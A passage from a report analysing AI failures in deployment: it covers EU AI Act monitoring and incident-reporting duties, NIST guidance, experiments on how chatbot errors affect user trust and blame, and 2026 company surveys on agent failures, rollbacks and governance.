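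*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 44 studies, many of which propose designs or prototypes while fewer test them in realistic settings. Selecting the studies involved a lot of judgment, and two reviewers' initial agreement on which full papers to include was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another team might have chosen different studies, but both reviews found the same main gap.

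A more useful experiment would add a monitor to a random selection of a company's AI systems and compare how long faults last with and without it.

Companies rely mostly on simple methods. HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* reports a June 2026 survey of 101 quality and technology leaders at US companies. HFS ran the survey with QualiZeal, a software-testing company that stands to gain if firms decide their current testing is inadequate.

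| Method in use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Manual review of a sample | 73% |
| Existing test software, adapted for AI | 61% |
| Monitoring of infrastructure | 59% |
| User feedback and incident reports | 49% |
| A dedicated AI validation platform | 24% |
| An external audit | 14% |

HFS calls the 73% "staggering" and argues that manual review can't catch the gradual drift that comes before a larger failure. That would be a serious problem for a company that relied on manual review alone, but the survey let respondents name several methods. Manually reviewing a well-drawn sample is also one of the few ways to learn the real error rate. The figures on bias and responsibility are more worrying. Only 47% measure bias and fairness, compared with 88% who measure accuracy, and 37% either share responsibility for AI quality among several teams or have nobody clearly accountable.

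With 101 respondents, each percentage could be off by up to ten points even in a random sample. Only 57% had generative AI in production, so some answers may describe older kinds of AI or systems still in testing.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, its term for suppliers, to monitor their high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Hiring software would normally qualify, but the retailer's assistant probably would not. The assistant is still covered by the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Those rules generally require that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and one of the complaints about Cursor's bot was that users did not know this.

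Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Providers must base this monitoring on a written plan. Under the July amendment, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore count. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so, and within these limits:

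- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The first report can be incomplete. Most reports go to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it generally reports to the EU's AI Office instead.

The time limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, not from the first harm. On its own, this rule would give companies a reason not to look for incidents, since an incident that nobody notices has no deadline. Article 72 is meant to prevent that by requiring providers to monitor their systems.

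Article 73 also affects rollback. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule covers investigations rather than emergency repairs. A company that saves an exact copy of the faulty version before rolling back can stop the harm and keep the evidence.

The start date for both articles can be read in two ways. The July amendment postponed the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, so on a literal reading both articles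 already apply.

The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead give the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting. This reading is probably more workable, because a duty on high-risk systems is hard to apply until the rules that define those systems take effect. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026, but it predates the amendment. A supplier that has a serious incident before December 2027 would be safer reporting it than relying on the later date.

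Many high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date may remain exempt for longer, because the Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private employer, however, could keep using hiring software from 2026 indefinitely without these duties applying, as long as the supplier does not significantly change the design.

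### Guidance in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, publishes voluntary guidance on AI. Its main publication on deployed systems, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a list of unsolved problems than a set of instructions. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The human-factors category covers whether a system is transparent to the people who use it, which the retailer's error rates would not show.

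Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and common terminology as "nascent", and report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. They leave open who should monitor a system and how often, among other questions. A company can use the six categories to look for gaps in its monitoring, but an auditor could not use them to decide whether that monitoring is good enough.

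Other NIST work has a narrower purpose or is unfinished. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. The proof gives companies a reason to monitor but does not specify what the retailer should measure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI.) On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which will succeed the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, for public comment.

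According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating the agency's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Until that work is done, a US retailer whose AI assistant invents a refund rule will have to adapt a procedure written for cyberattacks if it wants to follow an official one.

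## How errors change users' trust: the experiments

A chatbot that invents a refund rule can lose a customer's trust only if the customer finds out the rule is false. Otherwise, the customer may trust the chatbot as much as before, or more, because its answer was quick and clear. A customer who finds out may lose trust in the chatbot, the company that runs it, or AI generally. Researchers have studied all three kinds of lost trust, but mostly in separate experiments on volunteers with little at stake.

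### Whether people notice errors

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a new label on the screen leads people to follow fewer wrong answers, researchers often can't tell whether they became suspicious, checked the answers or used the tool less.

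Warning users that AI makes mistakes may not change how they treat its specific answers. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI as a source, but this did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. A customer may therefore agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe a chatbot's answer about refunds.

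Cues that make checking easier did better. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. A retailer could apply this by writing "This assistant sometimes gets refund deadlines wrong" next to a link to the refund policy, though it might also reconsider whether the assistant should answer refund questions.

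Relying less on a model is not always an improvement. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model. They tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and having the advice imply the answer without stating it. Each change reduced excessive reliance in at least some cases, but the changes generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

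Liu and colleagues observed 77 people solving quizzes, summarising articles or planning trips with a model whose replies contained planted, plausible false information. Those who relied too much on the model often copied whole paragraphs, did not read the task properly and kept returning to it for more help. Some hesitated over a false claim but then accepted it. An employer could look for similar behaviour in an internal assistant's logs, but Blanchard and colleagues report that field studies of organisations' own AI advisers are rare.

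### A betting experiment on trust in the tool

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured trust through bets in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. They had 297 people each judge about 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. For each answer, participants saw the system's stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then saw the result. The researchers used made-up questions that nobody could look up, so the confidence score was the main clue.

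Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide because it was never below 45% for a right answer or above 55% for a wrong one. A control group of 39 people saw only these normal answers. A second group of 30 saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more normal ones. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group. In a separate analysis of how each person's bets changed after the five errors, the drop was 1.4 cents.

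A third group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell much less, but they later won only 4.2 cents per question, close to the 4.0 cents won by the group that saw confident errors. The control group won 5.2 cents.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Answers judged correctly after question 40 | Total winnings after the errors |
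|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | $1.18 |

A single error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could easily be chance. Bets did not fall further beyond five errors. The groups had only 27 to 39 people each, so small differences between rows mean little.

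By the end, the people who saw five errors could judge the answers almost as well as the control group, but they still bet 1.5 cents less per question. The system had been reliable again for dozens of questions, so their caution was losing them money.

Distrust also spread to subjects on which the system had made no confident errors. When the confident errors were all in one subject, either maths or trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Customers who learn that a bot invents refund rules may therefore also doubt what it tells them about opening hours, though not as much.

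The experiment lasted 6.7 minutes on average, so it showed slow recovery over 45 questions, not over months. A customer who returns after a few weeks may have forgotten the error. But customers rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right, so they get fewer chances to regain trust. Most support bots also answer in a confident tone without giving a confidence score.

The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust. People bet on their own judgement of the answer, so someone who was sure that the system was wrong could still bet 10 cents. A low bet shows that a person was unsure when to believe the system, which is close to distrust but not the same.

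### What users say about their own trust

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of language models. Of these, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one.

Some participants said they adjusted their trust to the task. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but lowered that to 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. If people really behave this way, that would be close to appropriate reliance.

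A survey can't show that users actually check AI output. In this one, 38% said they always checked it, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. Yet some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite two much larger surveys that found less checking. In one, fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI-generated content, and in the other, 66% of employees relied on it without checking. The difference may be due to the sample, which the researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, or to people's wish to appear careful.

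The 49% is also hard to interpret. It may include both people who still trust language models and people who never did. About a third of participants said they had never experienced a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had. Anyone who believed a false answer without noticing the error would report no change in trust.

At least two of the people who reported losing trust seem to have lost it because the questionnaire showed them an example of a hallucination, and one of them wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they could not compare trust before and after an error. With chat logs, they could at least have checked whether people who reported a large loss of trust went on to use the tool less.

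### Blame for the company

A customer may think badly of a tool without thinking much worse of the company that uses it. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) tested whether people judge a brand differently for an algorithm's error than for the same error by an employee.

In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment company. If nothing had gone wrong, they rated it about equally whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31). If an error had cost customers money, they rated the company higher when an algorithm had caused the error (4.55) than when a manager had (3.63), though the algorithm's error still lowered the rating by a full point.

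In another experiment, 157 people could donate some of their $1.50 pay through a retailer that had run an offensive advertisement about Covid-19. They donated an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

Srinivasan and Abi attribute the leniency to how people perceive an algorithm's mind. In a study of a car recall, participants judged an algorithm less able to think and plan than employees, and less responsible for the harm. These judgments statistically accounted for only part of the difference in how participants rated the brand.

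The advantage disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human, and reversed in one case:

| What went wrong | Number of people | Brand rating if an algorithm erred | Brand rating if a person erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault led to a car recall | 251 | 4.59 | 4.17 |
| A program lost investors' money | 372 | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| The same, but the program was called Charles | same study | 3.74 | 3.63 |
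| An algorithm showed offensive tweets | 310 | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| The same, but the algorithm learned from data | same study | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| A university used wrong test scores for Asian American applicants | 400 | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| A university underrated these applicants' personalities | same study | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| A stylist chose unsuitable clothes without consulting the customer | 328 | 3.82 | 3.37 |
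| The same, but the stylist and customer chose together | same study | 3.41 | 3.48 |

Where the algorithm had an advantage, it was roughly 0.25 to 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. A modern support bot often has a name, learns from data and converses with customers. Any one of these features was enough to remove the advantage, and Cursor's "Sam" appears to have had all three. Companies may therefore be wrong to expect customers to excuse a chatbot because it is only software.

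Participants judged a university more harshly when an algorithm had underrated Asian American applicants on personality than when staff had, a result that matters for hiring software. People may think that judging character requires intuition, which they don't expect a program to have.

The pattern across these experiments is more convincing than any single result. All the participants read short descriptions of an error instead of experiencing one, and several differences only just reached statistical significance. Some figures in the accepted manuscript also look wrong. In one study, the two groups offered an organisation an average of 3.19 and 2.49 pieces of advice, but the reported overall average is 2.52, which is possible only if nearly everyone was in the second group.

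A final experiment, with 368 people, tested what a company should announce after an error. When an algorithm had caused a car fault, the brand scored 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers. When employees had caused the fault, people preferred supervision by managers. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks quotes Srinivasan's advice to companies that use people to supervise their algorithms: "it may be wiser to not publicize it."

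One experiment about cruise control is limited support for that conclusion, since a technical remedy may have seemed more fitting there. A customer misled by a chatbot may well want to hear that a person will check the next answer. Secrecy about who checks what can also backfire, as West Midlands Police found after its mistaken denials about AI.

### Trust in other AI systems

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied what people conclude about other systems after one has failed. They ran 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants, using scenarios in which governments used AI for tasks such as allocating benefits and enforcing the law. Participants generalised an algorithm's failure more broadly than a person's.

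If an AI program in one city wrongly stops a resident's disability benefit, these results suggest that people who hear about it will become more doubtful of another AI program than they would of another clerk after a clerk made the same error. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as a group whose members are much alike, but clerks as individuals, and they distinguish it from a general dislike of algorithms.

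This result can be consistent with the finding that people are more lenient when an algorithm errs, because blame and prediction depend on different things. How much we blame someone depends on what they intended and could have known, while a prediction about the next case depends on how similar it is to this one. If people think a program just follows its code, they have less reason to blame anyone for its error and more reason to expect the same error from similar programs. A resident could forgive the first city more readily than if a clerk had been at fault, and still distrust the program in the next city. A study could test this explanation directly by asking the same people how much blame they assign for an error and how likely they think similar programs are to repeat it.

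Some generalisation is sensible, although Longoni and colleagues describe people as overgeneralising, because two cities may have bought the same software and many support bots rely on the same few language models. The hospital risk score, for instance, was biased far beyond the hospital where researchers first studied it. But a failure by a chatbot that gives stored replies is weak evidence about one that uses a language model. Customers seldom know which kind they are dealing with, so they can't easily tell when one chatbot's failure is evidence about another chatbot.

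This kind of generalisation also spreads the harm from one company's failure to others. If one airline's chatbot invents a fare, customers may become warier of a competitor's chatbot that has never done so. The competitor then loses trust over an error it could not have prevented, and the airline at fault has less reason to test its chatbot properly because it bears only part of the harm.

### What an apology can do

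Companies usually apologise for known errors, and chatbots now do too. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made one of three errors: it gave the wrong time for a reservation, suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked solving problems, or cited an article that did not exist. The woman in the conversation pointed out the error, and participants then chose between apologies shown in pairs.

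A rote apology was just a "sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the error, and an empathic one described the error's effect on the user. The same corrected answer followed every apology.

| Error | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, with no significant difference between the other two |
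| Invented citation | No significant difference between any of the three |

The explanation for the biased advice was that it came from stereotypes in the training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. An invented citation is difficult to explain for a different reason. The chatbot's explanation was that it generated answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which is honest but also gives users good reason to doubt the next citation.

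When participants rated the errors themselves, they were not significantly angrier about one type than another, or more inclined to stop using the chatbot. But they were less willing to trust its next answer after a biased suggestion or an invented citation than after the wrong reservation time. A mistake about time zones has an obvious, limited cause, while a chatbot that invents one source might invent others.

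The experiment shows which apologies people prefer, but not whether an apology repairs trust. Ashktorab and colleagues included no version without an apology and did not measure trust again afterwards. The user in the story was also satisfied every time, because the corrected answer was right. The effect of a real apology is just as hard to isolate. Anysphere's apology for Cursor's invented rule came with a refund and new labels on AI replies, so even if trust had recovered, it would not have been clear which of the three was responsible. A better test would give some users an apology and others only the corrected answer, then record how often each group checked what the chatbot said next.

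### When an AI corrects a person

Some organisations use AI to catch employees' errors, perhaps hoping that customers will trust the combination more. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues tested this with 157 people who played students choosing courses with a human adviser (*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, 2026).

In half of the versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book or by asking an AI assistant to check, or else the AI flagged it automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to use the adviser again:

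| Who checked the courses | No error | Error, later corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| The AI, when the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| The AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The adviser's error accounted for about 15% of the variation in these ratings, a large effect for such an experiment. In the version without AI, general trust in the adviser was 85 out of 100 without an error and 64 with one. Participants trusted the AI about as much when it had caught an error as when there was none to catch.

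The penalty for the adviser looked smaller when AI was involved, but the difference could be due to chance. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Kim and colleagues also point out that the AI was always right and gave no reasons, so participants had little basis for judging it.

The experiment does not show what happens when the AI makes the error and a person passes it on, as happened at West Midlands Police. But it suggests that an organisation should not rely on a visible AI check to protect its employees' reputations. The check may still be worth having, because without it some students would sign up for the wrong course.

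### Whether incidents destroy trust

The experiments suggest that one AI error does not destroy trust, as people often say it can, at least when the consequences are small. In the betting game, one confident error had no clear effect, and people kept betting even after nine. A false promise about a refund or an invented drug in a medical record could damage trust far more, but nobody could ethically test that by deliberately harming people.

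Field data could help, but the usual figures are poor measures of trust. Binance's small net withdrawals, for example, don't show what its customers would have done without the theft.

A company could learn more by comparing customers who received a wrong answer with similar customers who received a right one. Suppose 2% of customers normally leave each month and a wrong answer raises this to 3%. The company would need about 3,800 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So if a bot gave wrong answers to only a few hundred people, it could drive some of them away without the company being able to tell.

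Complaints are also ambiguous, since they may rise after an incident because the bot has got worse or because customers have started to check its answers, which is a healthy response. Share prices are a less direct measure of trust because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn. A company can lose its customers' trust without its shares falling if those customers have nowhere else to go.

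A company that surveys only customers who complained measures the trust of people who noticed an error and misses those who still believe the wrong answer. Telling these customers about the error will probably lower their trust in the bot, but it also lets them act on the right information.

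## What companies do after a failure: the surveys of 2026

Customers can stop using an AI system that has failed them, but managers decide whether it stays in use for everyone else. After a failure, managers can add checks, withdraw the system or carry on as before. Several surveys in 2026 give some idea of which they choose, though most of the sponsors sell products or services that worrying results would help to promote.

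### Agents that passed their tests

In June the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed 157 companies with at least 100 employees about AI agents. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in the past year half of them had released an agent or language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer, and a quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated tests. The most common criticism, from 29%, was that the tests matched real outcomes poorly. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* adds that 21% cited bias or inconsistency in the tests and 18% cited a lack of explanations.

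The companies chose to take part, so *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* advises readers to treat the results as a rough indication. Managers whose agents had recently embarrassed their companies may have been more eager than most to respond. VentureBeat also benefits from findings that attract readers.

Despite their doubts, 34% of the companies already let changes to low-risk agents go live on automated tests alone, and another 33% were working to allow this within a year. (VentureBeat gives the total as 66%, presumably because of rounding.) These companies are removing the person who approves a change before release, not someone who reads every answer.

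A company can reasonably release changes automatically without fully trusting its tests, since a careful engineer would not fully trust any test. A retailer, for example, could put small changes through an automatic canary release and roll them back if quality dropped. But that requires monitoring, and only about a quarter of the companies ran real-time quality checks on live traffic. Even if all of those were among the 34% that released changes without a person's approval, about 9% of companies had neither approval nor real-time checks. Some of them may have read samples by hand, as most firms in the HFS survey did.

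VentureBeat repeated the survey in July with 108 companies. According to Renascence, the share that trusted automated tests rose to 13%, while 49% reported a failure that got past their tests, almost the same as in June. The share that complained of a poor match with real outcomes fell to 19%.

The rise in trust reflects the answers of about 14 companies in July, compared with eight in June. Chance would rarely produce such a difference between two random samples, but these samples were self-selected, and the July companies may have differed in kind from the June ones. The steady failure figure is even weaker evidence of whether the tests improved. If both surveys asked about the past year, they had eleven of the twelve months in common, so the figure could hardly have fallen.

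Trust rose mainly at companies that had not yet had a customer-facing failure, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. A short record without failures is weak grounds for trust. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, a company that has released ten agents without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 26%. It may also have had failures that nobody reported.

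### Why mature controls go with more withdrawals

Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 people in ten countries in early 2026. The respondents held senior roles at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and were responsible for using AI to communicate with customers (Sinch, *About "The AI Production Paradox" research*, 2026). Sinch excluded organisations with no plans to use AI this way.

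It asked whether a "governance failure" had ever led the organisation to roll back or shut down a deployed agent. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives these answers, rounded here:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of exposed personal data | 31% |
| Yes, because of hallucination or brand risk | 21% |
| Yes, because of a lack of auditability | 17% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 6% |
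| No | 23% |
| Don't know | 3% |

Altogether, 74% of the organisations that had put an agent into production had withdrawn one. A company counts towards this figure whether it restored last week's version for an hour or abandoned its chatbot for good, and even if it withdrew only one of twenty agents. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) puts the share of organisations with agents in production at 62%. If those are the organisations that answered the question, about 46% of the whole sample had withdrawn an agent, well below the "three in four enterprises" in the headlines.

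Among organisations that called their guardrails fully mature, the rollback rate was 81%. In *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, attributes this to the most advanced organisations "seeing failures sooner". This could be right. For example, an agent might fail at 90% of companies, whatever their controls. If companies with mature controls noticed and rolled back 90% of these agents, and other companies 80%, their rollback rates would be 81% and 72%.

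But companies with mature controls may run more agents. If each agent has a 25% chance of being withdrawn, a company with five agents has a 76% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with six has an 82% chance. Some of Sinch's results fit this explanation. Asia-Pacific leads the regions in both deployment and withdrawals, and financial firms with more mature guardrails are further along in deployment. However, the withdrawal rate for all financial firms was only 69%.

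Stricter standards would have a similar effect. A company that doesn't care about audit trails is unlikely to withdraw an agent for lacking one, so some of the 17% in the table may reflect caution rather than worse agents.

The seven-point gap could also be an artefact of the survey. Organisations rated their own guardrails, and one that withdrew an agent last year might now call its guardrails fully mature because it rebuilt them after the failure. Withdrawal rates also ranged from 63% in North America to 90% in France, so location alone could explain the gap if organisations with mature guardrails are concentrated where rates are high.

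Greater exposure and rebuilt controls seem at least as likely to be the explanation as better detection. To tell these explanations apart, Sinch would need to know how many agents each organisation ran, when it introduced its controls and how long each fault lasted before anyone noticed.

Sinch favors better communications infrastructure, which it sells, over better governance as a remedy. It reports that satisfaction with this infrastructure was the strongest predictor of successful deployment. Managers whose agents work well are likely to be happier with their infrastructure, so this doesn't show that buying a better product would help. Sinch (2026) also says that 86% of respondents had evaluated or were considering new communications providers. Sinch commissioned and sponsored the research, but says that it did not direct the findings and that an independent panel recruited the respondents.

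### How much of the problem is hallucination

ChatSee, which sells software that tracks failures in AI agents, found that hallucinations made up under 10% of the failures it observed (*New Research Finds Enterprise AI Failures Are Shifting Beyond Hallucinations*, 2026). Yet hallucination or brand risk accounted for about 28% of the withdrawals in Sinch's survey, and 74% of respondents to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk.

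These results can all be true because ChatSee counts failures, Sinch counts organisations that withdrew an agent, and McKinsey counts people who consider a risk important. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 agent failures are hallucinations. If one in ten hallucinations leads to a withdrawal, but only one in fifty other failures does, hallucinations will cause about 30% of withdrawals. Hallucinations may lead to withdrawal more often because an agent that fails to open a file can try again, while a refund rule it invents may reach a customer and then be reported in the press.

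ChatSee's figure for hallucinations may also be low because they are more likely than failed actions to go undetected. As companies give agents more to do, hallucinations will also make up a smaller share of failures even if their number stays the same, because more actions can go wrong. The low share is therefore not a reason to stop checking answers. ChatSee has an interest in saying that agents fail in many ways, since that strengthens the case for software that tracks all of them.

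### Why there is no single failure rate

*Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the last year. This figure is also widely quoted, but it does not confirm Sinch's 74% because the two surveys counted different events.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, June | 157 self-selected companies | An agent or feature that passed tests, then failed a customer in the past year | 50% | Attracts readers |
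| Sinch | Senior staff at large organisations with an agent in production | An agent ever withdrawn over a governance failure | 74% | Sells communications software |
| BSI, October | Businesses | Any AI failure in the past year | 75% | Sells training and services for AI governance |
| IBM, September | 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Middle East | An AI incident that reached the board or top executives in the past year | 80% | Sells AI governance software |
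| McKinsey, December–January | About 500 organisations | An AI-related incident | About 8% | Sells advice |

The IBM row comes from IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026). Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that the data come from executives' reports rather than an audit.

The last two rows show how much the wording and the sample matter. Only some incidents are serious enough to reach a board, so IBM's figure would have to be lower than McKinsey's in the same group of companies, but it is ten times higher. IBM surveyed large organisations several months later and counted agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions and security breaches, while McKinsey's respondents may have taken "incident" to mean something more serious.

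The average of the five figures, 57%, does not describe any real group of companies. One event could also lead a single company to answer "yes" to all five questions, for example if its chatbot passed its tests and then exposed a customer's data, and the board ordered staff to shut it down.

None of the surveys measures how often AI systems fail. To do that, they would have to count systems, or preferably answers and actions, as well as failures. A company with 100 reliable agents is more likely to report a failure than a company with one unreliable agent, so comparing companies by these percentages could make the one with the worse product look better.

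### Careful, but still automating

Some companies do become more careful. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) reports that the share with an AI governance programme rose from 24% in BSI's 2025 research to 38% in 2026. The share with a process for managing AI incidents rose from 29% (Hill, 2025, *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*) to 47% a year later (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). Differences between the samples may explain part of these increases. Since 75% of businesses had a failure and only 47% had a formal process for managing incidents, at least 28% had a failure but no such process.

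Companies often leave their rules unchanged after a failure. In IBM's survey, 40% of organisations where an incident reached senior leadership changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some of the other 60% may not have needed a new policy to fix a single fault, such as an outdated refund page. When IBM asked what executives do if they want to deploy AI faster than their governance allows, 56% said they continue within agreed risk limits and 33% said they delay.

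McKinsey's respondents seem less satisfied with how their organisations react. Almost 60% of those who had experienced an incident rated the response as satisfactory or worse, which McKinsey presents as a decline in confidence. But only about 40 of the 500 organisations (8%) had experienced one, so the percentage could be off by 15 points in either direction. It also includes people who rated the response "satisfactory", which is not usually a complaint.

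VentureBeat's July survey comes closest to showing how failure affects managers' trust. Companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed a customer trusted automated tests much less than other companies did, yet they were moving faster to remove people from release decisions. According to Renascence's headline, 85% of these companies were moving to do so.

VentureBeat concludes that failure speeds up automation, but companies that automate eagerly may have more failures because they release more agents. Pressure to cut costs could also cause both the automation and the failures. To find out whether failure changes behaviour, VentureBeat would have to follow the same companies from before their first failure.

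If failure does speed up automation, managers may have a defensible reason. A person may well have approved the agent that failed, so the failure is evidence against human review as well as against the tests. Better tests, a small first release and automatic rollback could reasonably replace a manager who approves everything, but relying on the same tests that missed the last fault would be reckless. The survey figures do not distinguish between these two approaches.

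Companies that withdraw an AI agent rarely seem to give up on AI. Sinch found that 98% of respondents were increasing their AI investment in 2026, which must include nearly all of those who had withdrawn an agent. This suggests that managers lose trust in a particular agent or test much more readily than in automation itself. But ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* cites a 2025 Gartner analysis suggesting that some companies were backtracking on AI customer service and rehiring staff.

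Some companies may be unable to withdraw an AI system quickly. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security specialists, asked people in those professions in Europe how fast their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. Only 21% said within half an hour, and 59% did not know. Someone else in the organisation may know, and a company can find out by timing a shutdown in a drill.
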